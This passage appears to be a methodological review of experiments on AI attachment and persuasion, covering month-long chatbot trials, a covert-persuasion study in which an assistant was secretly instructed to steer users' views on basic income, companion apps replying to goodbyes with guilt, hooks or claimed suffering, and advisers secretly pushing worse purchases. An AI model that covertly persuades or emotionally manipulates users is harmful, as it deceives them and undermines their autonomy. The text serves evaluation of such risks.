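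Randomisation also can't isolate the effect of using a chatbot if every group uses one. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants became slightly less lonely over the month, but because no group went without a chatbot, the change could have been due to holidays or the time of year.

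People who talked for longer each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. Since participants chose how long to talk, this may only mean that lonely people talked more. After adjusting for daily use, Fang and colleagues found that voice users were less emotionally dependent than text users. But voice had made people talk for longer, with just over six minutes a day for the expressive voice and a little over four for text. The adjustment therefore compares a typical voice user who talked for six minutes with an unusually keen text user who talked for just as long and may already have been more prone to dependence. An intent-to-treat comparison of the voice and text groups would avoid this problem.

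| Trial | Length | What chance decided | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | Warmth, topic and memory | No |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 days | Text or voice, and topic | No |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Replika or word games | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three weeks | Flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or none | Yes |
| Akbulut and colleagues (advice) | Five days | No personalisation, memory, or a profile from a survey | No |

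### Deciding how long to run it

The warm models' lead in engagement fell from 11 points to 4 over the month, so a trial that stopped after one session would have overestimated how much people enjoy a warm AI. Boredom with the warm models would explain only about half of this drop, because their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold models rose by 0.19.

Other effects appeared only after repeated contact. A month after a single conversation, people who had talked to a warm model were no more interested in AI companionship, and no more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, than people who had talked to a cold one. After four weeks of conversations, warm models had raised interest in companionship by about 6 points out of 100 and belief in AI consciousness by about 5. But people's sense of whether their AI was more like a tool or a friend hardly changed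 after the end of the first week, when the researchers first asked about it, so a week might have been enough to measure that outcome.

Participants' sadness at parting from the AI grew by an average of about 2 points a week over the trial, and slightly faster with warmer models. Most of the increase came in the final week, so the bond may still have been growing, or people may have noticed an existing bond only because it was about to end. Their feeling that the AI understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models.

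Randomisation protects the comparison between warm and cold models, including any difference in how quickly the groups changed, but it can't show what caused a trend that all the groups shared. By the fourth week, everyone had also grown used to the questionnaire and was nearing the end of the payments. Akbulut and colleagues have the same difficulty interpreting the growth in closeness over their five-day study, because no participant used the chatbot only once. A team could randomly assign people to take part for two, four or eight weeks and ask them all the same questions in the same calendar week. Some would be about to finish while others still had a month to go, which would help to separate a growing bond from the effect of nearing the end.

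### Measuring attachment

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by asking people how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 100, that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. People might have agreed because they would miss the AI or because they would miss easy work that paid £12 an hour. On the other weekly questions, warm models raised people's sense of being understood by about 10 points, but raised their reliance on the AI and their comfort in confiding in it by less than 3 points each.

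The researchers added the optional goodbye as a test of behaviour because people don't always describe their feelings accurately. Pay was fixed, so a goodbye took up unpaid time. The 44% who said goodbye had an average sadness score of 66, compared with 36 for everyone else.

People also say goodbye out of politeness. Roughly 28% of those who had only one conversation with the AI said goodbye, about half the odds found after a month of contact. The difference suggests that a month of contact gives people some reason beyond politeness to say goodbye, though the two groups were again recruited separately. On average, warm models didn't get significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, because people said goodbye unusually often to the coldest model. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 16% felt worse about the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other levels of warmth.

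The questionnaires in the other trials also had problems. Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average at the first reading, taken after a week of use, was only 1.45. Any dependence that had already formed by then counted as part of the baseline. Guingrich and Graziano asked how much Replika had affected people's relationships, but one of their main measures ignored whether the effect was good or bad, so a man who phoned his sister more often because of Replika could get the same score as one who stopped phoning her. On this measure, people who thought of Replika as more human reported larger effects. But the researchers couldn't assign anyone to think of it that way, and people who tend to describe their experiences in strong terms might rate both Replika's humanness and its effects highly.

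Measuring participants' behaviour sometimes reveals changes that a questionnaire misses. Akbulut and colleagues counted the personal details in participants' messages and found that the number grew faster for people whose chatbot had a memory, even though those people did not report confiding any more than the others.

Psychologists disagree about whether evidence like this shows attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes a review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 studies. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but find that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues the opposite, that all four of attachment theory's established markers appear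 in people's use of AI companions: wanting to stay close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing on them as a secure base from which to face the world.

The reviewers' doubts seem reasonable when applied to these trials. The sadness question covers one of the four markers with a single item. Kirk and colleagues' measure of reliance combines wishing to discuss problems with the AI and having used information from it, and a satisfied user of a recipe app could report the second. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* makes a similar criticism of questionnaires on AI dependence. Researchers have adapted many of them from scales for internet or smartphone addiction, and some may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from practical dependence. A programmer who can't work when a coding assistant is down might score high without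 being fond of it.

Newer work tries to distinguish these. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial, describes a 15-item AI Attachment Scale that the psychologists Kasturiratna and Hartanto developed with 1,259 people. It gives separate scores for emotional closeness, using AI in place of human contact, and treating the AI with moral respect. The editorial also proposes studying how hard people find it to adapt when they lose one particular AI relationship, as distinct from AI in general. A trial could test this by replacing the companion for one session with an equally capable but unfamiliar chatbot. People attached to the companion would want it back, while people who mainly need the help would carry on much as before.

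Someone evaluating an AI's influence doesn't have to decide whether the bond is attachment, because even a bond too weak for a psychologist to call attachment would matter if it made people more likely to agree to a harmful request. Knowing which of these measures, if any, predicts that agreement would be far more useful, but none of these trials reports it.

### Wanting without liking

Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it out). The two usually go together, but a long-time smoker may crave cigarettes while enjoying them less and less.

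To look for this pattern, the researchers estimated two trends for each participant: liking, measured by how likeable and engaging the person found the AI from day to day, and wanting, measured by sadness at parting from week to week. Both trends rose for 45.2% of people and both fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the AI more without growing sadder at parting. The remaining 23.0% grew sadder while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues describe as a signal of dependency.

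Kirk and colleagues then calculated a *number needed to harm*, a figure from epidemiology for how many people must be exposed to something before one additional person is affected. It is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the exposed group and the comparison group. For warm models compared with cold ones, it was 23, or about 4 extra people in every 100. Combined with the trial's odds ratio of 1.28, this difference implies that around 21% of people with cold models fitted the profile, compared with around 25% of people with warm ones. For people who discussed personal matters with a warm model, compared with people who debated policy with a cold one, the number needed to harm was 11, or about 9 extra people in every 100.

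The figure of 23 is less certain than it looks, because its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test, which tests only for an increase. A conventional 95% confidence interval would therefore run from about zero to about 9 extra people per 100. The evidence for the combined figure of 11 is considerably stronger (p = 0.002).

"Harm" is also a strong word for what the researchers counted. They sorted people only by the direction of the two trends, so someone whose liking fell by a point and whose sadness rose by a point had the same profile as someone who dreaded every session and couldn't stay away. The sadness trend rests on only four weekly answers, the last given when the AI was about to disappear. People in this group may be at greater risk of something worse, but the trial was too short to find out.

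### Whether attachment made people easier to persuade

The trial also collected the data most useful for evaluating an AI's influence. About 1,000 participants spent the month discussing policy with the AI. They picked a topic from a menu of 25, the AI argued in favour of a proposal, and they rated their support for it before and after. Because the researchers had assigned warmth at random, they could compare these shifts across the five doses to see whether a warm AI is more persuasive than a cold one. Kirk and colleagues don't report the answer, or whether people became easier to persuade over the weeks. They leave the weekly tasks on moral dilemmas, charitable donations and staying in the study to a separate manuscript. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's research, suggests that an AI could use its rapport with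 someone to persuade them more effectively, but gives no result on this from the trial.

The effect of warmth should be easy to estimate from these data, but the effect of repetition will be harder. Participants chose their own topics, and many may have started with the ones they cared about most. If the AI changed opinions more in the fourth week than earlier, participants could have come to trust it, or they could have reached topics on which they had no firm views. The before-and-after ratings would also miss any slow drift in a person's general outlook between conversations.

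The closest evidence so far concerns advice. The small increase in reliance on warm models was measured partly by asking whether people had acted on the AI's advice or used its information that week. Akbulut and colleagues found that people became more willing to take the chatbot's advice over the five days. At the end, they also asked participants to judge the AI's suggestions for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than other participants. They accepted slightly more of the plausible ones, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Someone might take more advice from a familiar chatbot because they feel close to it or because its earlier advice was good, and only the first reason would help a scammer.

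### Deciding when to stop

Besides the safeguards for individual participants that a review board will require, the team needs a rule for stopping the whole trial early if participants are getting worse. That rule can only use measurements taken during the trial. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety and loneliness only before and after the month, so they could not have used those scores to detect a decline in the second week. They also collected daily mood ratings, in which warm models improved mood more than cold ones at first, but the benefit faded over the month.

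A short weekly questionnaire on wellbeing would give earlier warning, but the team should set the threshold for stopping before the trial begins. If the team checks the results four times and stops at the first difference that is significant at the 5% level, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 13%. The team can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check.

A pilot can catch some problems before the main trial. Akbulut and colleagues ran one with 119 people over two days, read the conversations, and noticed that the model sometimes made them more emotional. They rewrote its instructions before going further.

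The team should also keep measuring after the last session. Guingrich and Graziano followed their participants for another four weeks to compare continued use of Replika and the word games. A person who keeps returning to a chatbot after the payments stop probably does so because they want to.

### What a month of assigned use leaves out

A participant who attended all 21 sessions of the four-week trial talked to the AI for roughly 2 to 3.5 hours in total. The average participant in the trial by Fang and colleagues spent about 2.5 hours. Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour every evening exceeds either total within four days.

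Extending the trends from a trial of several weeks to later months would be unwise. If sadness at parting kept rising by 2 points a week, it would rise by the full length of the 100-point scale in a year. The bond might level off after two months, fade as the novelty wore off, or deepen after the AI had helped someone through a bereavement or a divorce.

The participants also differ from people who seek out a companion. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) is based on diaries and interviews with 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI. These relationships began with needs that other people weren't meeting and deepened because the AI was always available and asked for little. They broke down when the AI lost its continuity or no longer seemed enough, and often resumed later. A sample chosen to represent the UK population will include few such people, and the average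 can hide the effect on them. If a warm AI raised the attachment of one person in twenty by 40 points and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect would be 2 points.

Paying participants changes who stays in a trial. About a quarter of the Character.AI users who answered the second survey in *Living with AI Companions* had stopped using chatbots. Outside a trial, people who tire of a companion can delete it, so the relationships that last for months belong mostly to people who didn't tire of theirs. A paid trial keeps many of the bored people in the sample, so its finding that warm models become less engaging may be correct for the average adult but wrong for the people an evaluator worries about most.

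The trial also used a limited AI. Llama-3.1-70B was far smaller than the leading models even then, and participants used it at set times in a research study. They hadn't chosen its name or character.

Researchers could come closer to studying relationships that people choose for themselves by recruiting people who already have an AI companion and randomly asking half of them to take a week's break from it. This would test the effects of a bond that formed over months without creating a new one, but the most attached users might be the least willing to sign up.

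## Testing covert persuasion during ordinary chatbot use

Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could steer its users by instructing its chatbot to slip an argument into conversations about other things. The experiment ran in the summer of 2026 with 3,160 American voters. For eight weeks, an AI assistant argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (UBI) whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had a single, openly persuasive conversation about it.

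### How the experiment worked

The researchers built their own assistant so they could control its hidden instructions. It offered web search, voice and file uploads like a commercial product, and participants could import their preferences from the AI they already used. The team emailed nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. During the first four weeks, participants got used to the assistant by doing paid weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

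The team then randomly assigned 1,422 people to the covert assistant and 1,106 to an unmodified one. Another 632 used the unmodified assistant for the eight weeks and had the overt conversation at the end. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject they liked.

The covert assistant had instructions to "gently guide the conversation" towards or away from UBI, whichever opposed the participant's view. It could add one or two sentences on the subject, at most once per conversation, and only where they fitted. If a second model judged a closing paragraph about UBI to be forced, the software deleted it before the participant saw it.

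Velez and colleagues chose UBI because they thought opinions on it would be easy to shift. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians of both parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it bears on everyday subjects such as jobs and money. AI companies also have some interest in it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

At the end, participants answered three questions about UBI, had a final conversation with the chatbot, and answered the questions again. In the overt group, the chatbot argued against each participant's view of UBI. Everyone else talked with it about autumn. About 81% of each group completed this survey, so differences in who dropped out are unlikely to explain the results.

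### Receiving the message

People must receive a message before they can accept it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) take this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They point out that most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because they pay people to have the conversation. A political campaign would have to find people willing to talk. When the researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and offered $1 for a chat, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

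A company with a popular assistant already has an audience, but a relevant subject still has to come up and the assistant has to act on it. In the eight-week experiment, people in the covert group averaged about 65 conversations each. A classifier applied afterwards found that about 18 of these included a message that could have led the assistant to UBI. The assistant mentioned UBI in about two of those 18 and clearly argued its assigned side in only 1.2. 40% of the group never saw it mention UBI at all.

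Velez and colleagues conclude that a chatbot has few natural chances to raise a chosen subject. Economic problems came up in only 1.8% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. But the assistant also passed up most of the chances it had, raising UBI in only 11% of the conversations that the classifier counted as openings. When the researchers tested the instructions on opening messages from the first month, the assistant raised UBI in 23% to 30% of conversations. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations in the experiment itself, perhaps because the first month's tasks had included researching economic data.

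After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered UBI. The team then put an economic news story at the top of everyone's daily digest and, a week later, added suggested topics about the economy to the home page. All the groups got these features, so the comparison between them stayed fair. The number of people encountering UBI for the first time rose from about 32 a week to more than 100, and exposure reached 60% by the end. Velez and colleagues emphasise the 40% who still hadn't encountered UBI. But the increase after two modest, late changes also shows how easily a company can influence what its users talk about.

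### Accepting the message

The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions towards the assistant's side by 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069), or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The overt conversation moved them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as far. For a hypothetical ballot on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the researchers estimated that the covert assistant would have changed the vote by about 1 percentage point (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the overt conversation by 21 points.

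Participants also answered one of the UBI questions every week. None of the seven weekly estimates differed significantly from zero, and they showed no clear growth. This is weak evidence against a gradual build-up because most of the group had received nothing for the first five weeks. If the effect had grown in proportion to exposure, it would have been only about 0.02 SD by then, or about one standard error of a weekly estimate. Delivering the argument at a steady rate from the first week would test for a build-up much better.

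The ten-to-one ratio also depends partly on timing. Participants rated UBI minutes after the overt conversation, but a covert argument might have reached them weeks before the final survey. In an earlier experiment on immigration, Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a single conversation kept 57% of its effect after five weeks. If the overt conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, its effect would fall to about 0.2 SD, still six times the covert effect.

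The team had planned to repeat the survey four weeks later, which would have shown how long both effects lasted. It dropped this follow-up because the covert effect was so small.

### What the complier effect rules out

If the covert assistant had so little influence only because it rarely got to make its argument, the people who did hear the argument should have changed their views about as much as those in the overt conversation. People who talk to a chatbot about jobs and taxes may already think differently about UBI, so Velez and colleagues tested this with the complier effect, which here is the average effect on people who heard the argument because of their assignment.

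Among those who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of hearing the assistant argue its side at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect on the whole group by this rise gives the complier effect:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

If the argument had moved the people it reached by 0.36 SD, the average effect across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 SD, well above the top of the confidence interval for the observed effect. The fact that about half the group never heard the argument therefore can't fully explain the result. Those who did hear it moved only about a fifth as far as people in the overt conversation.

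EGAP's guide *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* explains the two assumptions behind this calculation. The first is that there are no *defiers*, who in this trial would be people who heard the argument only if they were not assigned to hear it. This is very plausible, since fewer than 1% of people in the other groups heard it. The second is the *exclusion restriction*, which requires that assignment changed opinions only through the treatment, here a conversation where the assistant argued its side. This is less certain, because some people heard the assistant mention UBI without clearly taking a side, and the calculation counts them as unreached. If those mentions changed any minds in the intended direction, the true complier effect is smaller than 0.07 SD.

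The calculation also treats someone who heard the argument once the same as someone who heard it six times. *Coarsening Bias* (Marshall, 2016) shows that reducing a treatment of varying strength to a yes or no can exaggerate its effect. In a study of British voters, measuring education only by whether people finished high school would have overstated its effect on voting Conservative by a factor of three. In the covert group, people who heard the argument at all heard it in 2.7 conversations on average. The 0.07 SD is therefore the effect of a few mentions, and a single mention probably did less. Dividing 0.034 by the 1.2 persuasive conversations per person gives a rough average of 0.03 SD per conversation.

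The people the covert assistant reached might also have been unusually hard to persuade. The overt conversation's 0.36 SD effect is an average over everyone assigned to it, including people who never talk about the economy. But this would explain the gap only if the people the covert assistant reached were about five times as resistant as the average participant.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people who heard the argument more often changed their opinions more. They ran each participant's conversations from the first four weeks through the covert instructions to predict how often the subject would come up. The third with the most predicted mentions later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the lowest third, but they were no more persuaded. At 0.03 SD per conversation, the one extra conversation would have moved opinions by only about 0.03 SD, and the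 trial was too small to detect that difference between thirds.

Some of the effect may have faded before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey. Among them, the complier effect was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. The researchers didn't randomly assign these recent conversations, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even an effect of 0.14 SD would be about two-fifths of the overt conversation's effect.

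A weak model doesn't explain the result well either. Most participants used DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% ever switched to the alternative, Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, a direct conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. Claude models were also the most persuasive of the seven models in the surveys by Chen and colleagues.

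The most likely explanation is that passing mentions are much less persuasive than a sustained argument. When the covert assistant raised UBI, the sentences that named it totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat, where participants had nothing else to discuss.

### Whether a hidden aim makes persuasion weaker

The overt conversation was longer, more focused and more recent than the covert assistant's mentions, so comparing their effects doesn't show how much concealment mattered. The team's pilot about social media gives a better idea. In the third week, before the UBI experiment, the team paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. The assistant argued for the mental health benefits of social media to a randomly chosen half, while hiding this aim, and gave the other half a balanced account.

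The one-sided assistant moved opinions by 0.168 SD compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the covert mentions of UBI. The difference was 0.101 SD three weeks later. By the final survey, nine weeks after the pilot ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. Velez and colleagues hadn't registered the pilot's analysis in advance, and opinions about social media may be easier to change than opinions about UBI. Still, an assistant with a hidden aim changed people's minds when they were already discussing the subject.

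Covert influence can be larger still when people ask for advice about a choice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult AI advisers about decisions such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers increased preferences for the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones, yet more than three quarters of participants called them helpful. A user who asks what to buy has already raised the subject and may have no opinion to overcome, so a company could have much more influence over its users' purchases than over their politics.

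### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was biased (0.12 SD) and trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD each). These results only just reached statistical significance, and the questions were a late, exploratory addition to the study.

The covert group sent about as many messages as the other participants and trusted the assistant just as much. But the team was paying everyone to have ten conversations a week, so someone who disliked the assistant had a reason to stay. To learn how many users a company would lose, researchers would need to see who kept using the assistant after the payments stopped.

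A company caught covertly persuading users may also lose some influence over those who stay. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics. When people were told beforehand that ChatGPT was biased against their party, its effect fell by 28% and they wrote longer, more argumentative replies.

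In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some participants a general warning, just before a conversation, that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate. The warning cut the change in their opinions by 48%. Participants in the eight-week trial read a notice about persuasive information in the consent form, weeks before the covert persuasion began. Even if that notice had halved the covert effect, the effect without it would have been only about 0.07 SD. The notice also can't easily explain the gap between the covert and overt effects, because both groups had read it.

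### Whether trust made a difference

Chen, Kalla and colleagues expected chatbots to become more persuasive as people came to trust them and form one-sided relationships with them. The eight-week trial offers a small test of the prediction about trust. The effect was 0.060 SD among participants who had trusted the assistant before the covert persuasion began, compared with 0.021 SD among those who hadn't.

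The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about −0.05 to 0.13 SD. The data are therefore as consistent with trust making no difference as with trust multiplying the effect several times. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to trust the assistant, so those who trusted it may be more open to persuasion in general. Moreover, trust in a useful assistant is different from attachment.

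### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Velez and colleagues argue that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI persuasion poses to democracies. In their view, a company that tried to influence its users subtly would have little effect, but more frequent or forceful persuasion would be easier for users and outside auditors to notice. When the researchers generated overtly persuasive replies to participants' messages, a model trained to predict what users like scored them 0.41 standard deviations lower than the covert replies. Chances for political persuasion are also rare in ordinary use. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, even though the midterms were approaching.

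Simon also thinks that persuasiveness is the easy part for an AI, that getting people's attention is harder, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looks for effects in that year's midterms and finds little. In one campaign that used chatbots to send text messages, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Tadepalli adds that Republicans paid for about 90% of AI-generated advertising and still did worse than the polls predicted. The reply rate is good evidence that few people received the message. The election result is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons, which could have hidden a small benefit from the advertisements.

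But the experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The team changed only the assistant's instructions, and these told it to hold back. A company could also train its model to be persuasive. In a study of over 42,000 people that Simon describes, such training made more difference than the model's size. The company could also favour certain sources in search results and use its home page and daily digest to steer conversations from the first day. Velez and colleagues acknowledge several of these possibilities. They also note that a provider could push users in a general political direction, which would create more openings to persuade but give auditors more chances to detect it.

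How well detection protects people depends on who is looking. Auditors can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare its answers, but they may miss an instruction that applies only to certain users or only after months of conversation. Audits also do little about a scammer who runs a model privately and abandons the account as soon as someone becomes suspicious.

Even a 1-point shift could change the winner of a close election, though this trial can't establish that the covert assistant would have moved any votes.

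### How far the result applies

The experiment is good evidence that occasional, brief mentions by a general assistant have little effect on opinions about one economic policy. The participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters as a whole, and fewer than one in a thousand invitees enrolled. Velez and colleagues expect the effect to be even smaller on a more polarised issue.

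The 0.034 SD result doesn't estimate the influence of AI companions, because the assistant didn't behave like a friend and the team didn't measure attachment to it. The assistant also never asked for a personal favour, and participants gave up nothing by changing their minds about UBI. A companion could ask a lonely user for a loan at any time, without waiting for the conversation to turn to economics as the covert assistant had to. Every user it asked would receive the message, which would remove the covert assistant's first obstacle, but the experiment doesn't show how many would agree.

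## Measuring costly behaviour with small, safe stakes

To find out whether an AI could persuade someone to hand over their savings, researchers have to watch people give something up, and ethics rules limit them to something small. They use a *proxy outcome*, a harmless measure that stands in for the harmful one. For example, giving 50p of a study bonus to charity because a chatbot asked is slightly similar to sending money to a scammer. How much an evaluator can learn from the donation depends on how similar the two acts are.

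### Choosing a proxy outcome

A proxy should be something people actually do. In their petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues first asked participants whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website and enter their name and email address, and the researchers counted only the people who finished. If they had counted everyone who said yes, they could have included people who were just being polite and gave up at the form.

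The act should require enough sacrifice to make people hesitate, but it should be reversible. Researchers can't tell which chatbot is more persuasive if nearly everyone agrees to the request, and a debriefing can't undo a permanent loss. Participants can't take back a family secret they have typed into a chat, whereas they can delete an app or get a refund from the research team.

People should also have similar reasons for doing the small act and the harmful one, which is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose an evaluator thinks that attached users agree to harmful requests because they don't want to disappoint their companion. A gift to a children's charity is a poor proxy, since people may give because they care about children. A gift towards the companion's "running costs" would be closer. The evaluator can test whether attachment affects giving by comparing people who know the companion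 with people who have never spoken to it. If both groups give the same amount, either attachment doesn't make people more generous or this request doesn't draw on it.

Opinions are the easiest proxy to collect, but in the petition experiments the effects on opinions hardly predicted the effects on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the AI conversation in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Both figures are imprecise. With only 15 versions, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. But the strategy that changed opinions most, giving people facts about the issue, was the least effective at getting signatures. An evaluator who used opinion ratings to find the most dangerous version of a chatbot could therefore pick the wrong one.

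### Staying in a chat

The least an AI can ask of someone is a little more time. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. They had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon or hinted at something worth staying for. Others claimed that the AI would suffer, or role-played grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

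To measure the effect of these replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite farewell and 98 seconds after a hook ("before you go, I want to say one more thing"). The averages for the four other manipulative replies ranged from 42 to 63 seconds.

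Curiosity explained part of the extra time that the hook kept people in the chat, while enjoyment explained none of it. But participants rated these feelings only after the chat had ended, so some may have inferred from having stayed that they were curious. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye, and in 75% of them the participant said again that they were leaving.

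Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested whether the hook worked better after a longer conversation. Half the participants talked to the chatbot for 5 minutes before saying goodbye and half for 15, and the hook was equally effective in both groups. De Freitas and colleagues explain that a hook works by making people aware that there is something they don't know, which can happen with a stranger.

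Relationships may still affect influence, since the experiment tested only the hook and ten extra minutes with a chatbot barely amounts to a relationship. De Freitas and colleagues point out that tactics based on guilt or obligation might work better after much longer or more intimate contact. But time spent after a hook is a poor proxy for attachment, because it mostly reflects curiosity.

### Agreeing to a harmless request

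In the seven-day trial by Gressel and colleagues, volunteers texted both an AI partner and a human partner, each for at least 15 minutes a day. The AI then got 46% of the 22 people to install a productivity app, and the human got 18% to install a puzzle app.

With so few people, both figures are very uncertain. Ten people out of 22 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 65%, and four out of 22 gives one of about 7% to 39%. These intervals overlap, but comparing them isn't the right test, because the same people received both requests. The test depends on how many people agreed to only one request:

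- If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, then six people agreed only to the AI's request and nobody agreed only to the human's. If the two partners were equally persuasive, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.03).
- If nobody installed both apps, then ten people agreed only to the AI's request and four only to the human's. A split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time (p = 0.18).

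Gressel and colleagues describe the difference as significant. By this test, the p-value is below the usual 5% threshold only if everyone who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's. Even then, the rough confidence interval for the AI's lead of 27 percentage points is wide, from 9 to 46 points. If nobody agreed to both requests, the interval runs from −4 to 59 points.

The ten people who dropped out add to the uncertainty. If all of them would have refused both requests, the AI would have succeeded with 31% of the people who enrolled and the human with 13%.

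The volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy (p = 0.007), but that doesn't show that trust led them to install the app, because they had more contact with the AI too, sending it 70% to 80% of their messages.

No group in that trial received the request from an unfamiliar AI, but the petition experiments (14,779 participants) measured the effect of one. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot promoted a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people who discussed a neutral subject. In the second, the difference was 19.7 points.

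The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. A signature is therefore a better proxy for recruitment through companionship, where a group could use the same method to get sympathisers to act, than for investment scams, where the scammer often has to create the wish to invest first.

### Giving away study money

Researchers can measure compliance by how much money people donate. Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,888 people chat by text for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional canvassers, or a control AI that kept to a non-political subject. Participants could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers, who were paid £140 an hour, came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

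Compared with the control chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence (95% confidence interval 16.6 to 26.0) and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6). The share of people who gave was 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and its donors gave 12.9 pence more on average.

This trial is good evidence that an AI can persuade strangers to donate real money in a single conversation. But the researchers had told the AI to explain what donations achieve, and many donors, unlike scam victims, would probably be happy with their decision in hindsight. The trial shows how well an AI can make an honest case for giving, which may be a different skill from getting someone to act against their own interests.

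In the first petition experiment, the researchers also varied the stakes by randomly giving participants a bonus of £0.50, £1, £2 or £4 and letting them donate some of it. Across all groups, the AI increased the share of the bonus that people donated by 4.9 percentage points, or about 8 pence. In the groups with £2 or £4, the increase was 12 pence, roughly 4% of their average bonus. The increase in pence was therefore almost proportional to the size of the bonus, though even £4 is very little to lose.

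Other trials found no effect on donations. In the manipulation studies by Akbulut and colleagues, participants either talked to an AI that argued for one side of a policy or read cards that favoured one side. Those who talked to the AI were more likely to agree to sign a petition, but not detectably more likely to donate part of a bonus worth about £3. Maier and colleagues also found no effect on donations.

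The AI in the charity trial spent the whole conversation on the donation, while the AI in the policy studies argued about a policy and the request for money came later. The comparison groups also differed. Akbulut and colleagues compared the AI with written arguments on the same side, so any effect of the arguments themselves would have been present in both groups.

### How long the effects last

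In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back. About four and a half months after their conversation, people from the charity trial received a new £1 and decided again how much to donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this decision. People who had talked to the AI gave 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to a canvasser (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0). The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance.

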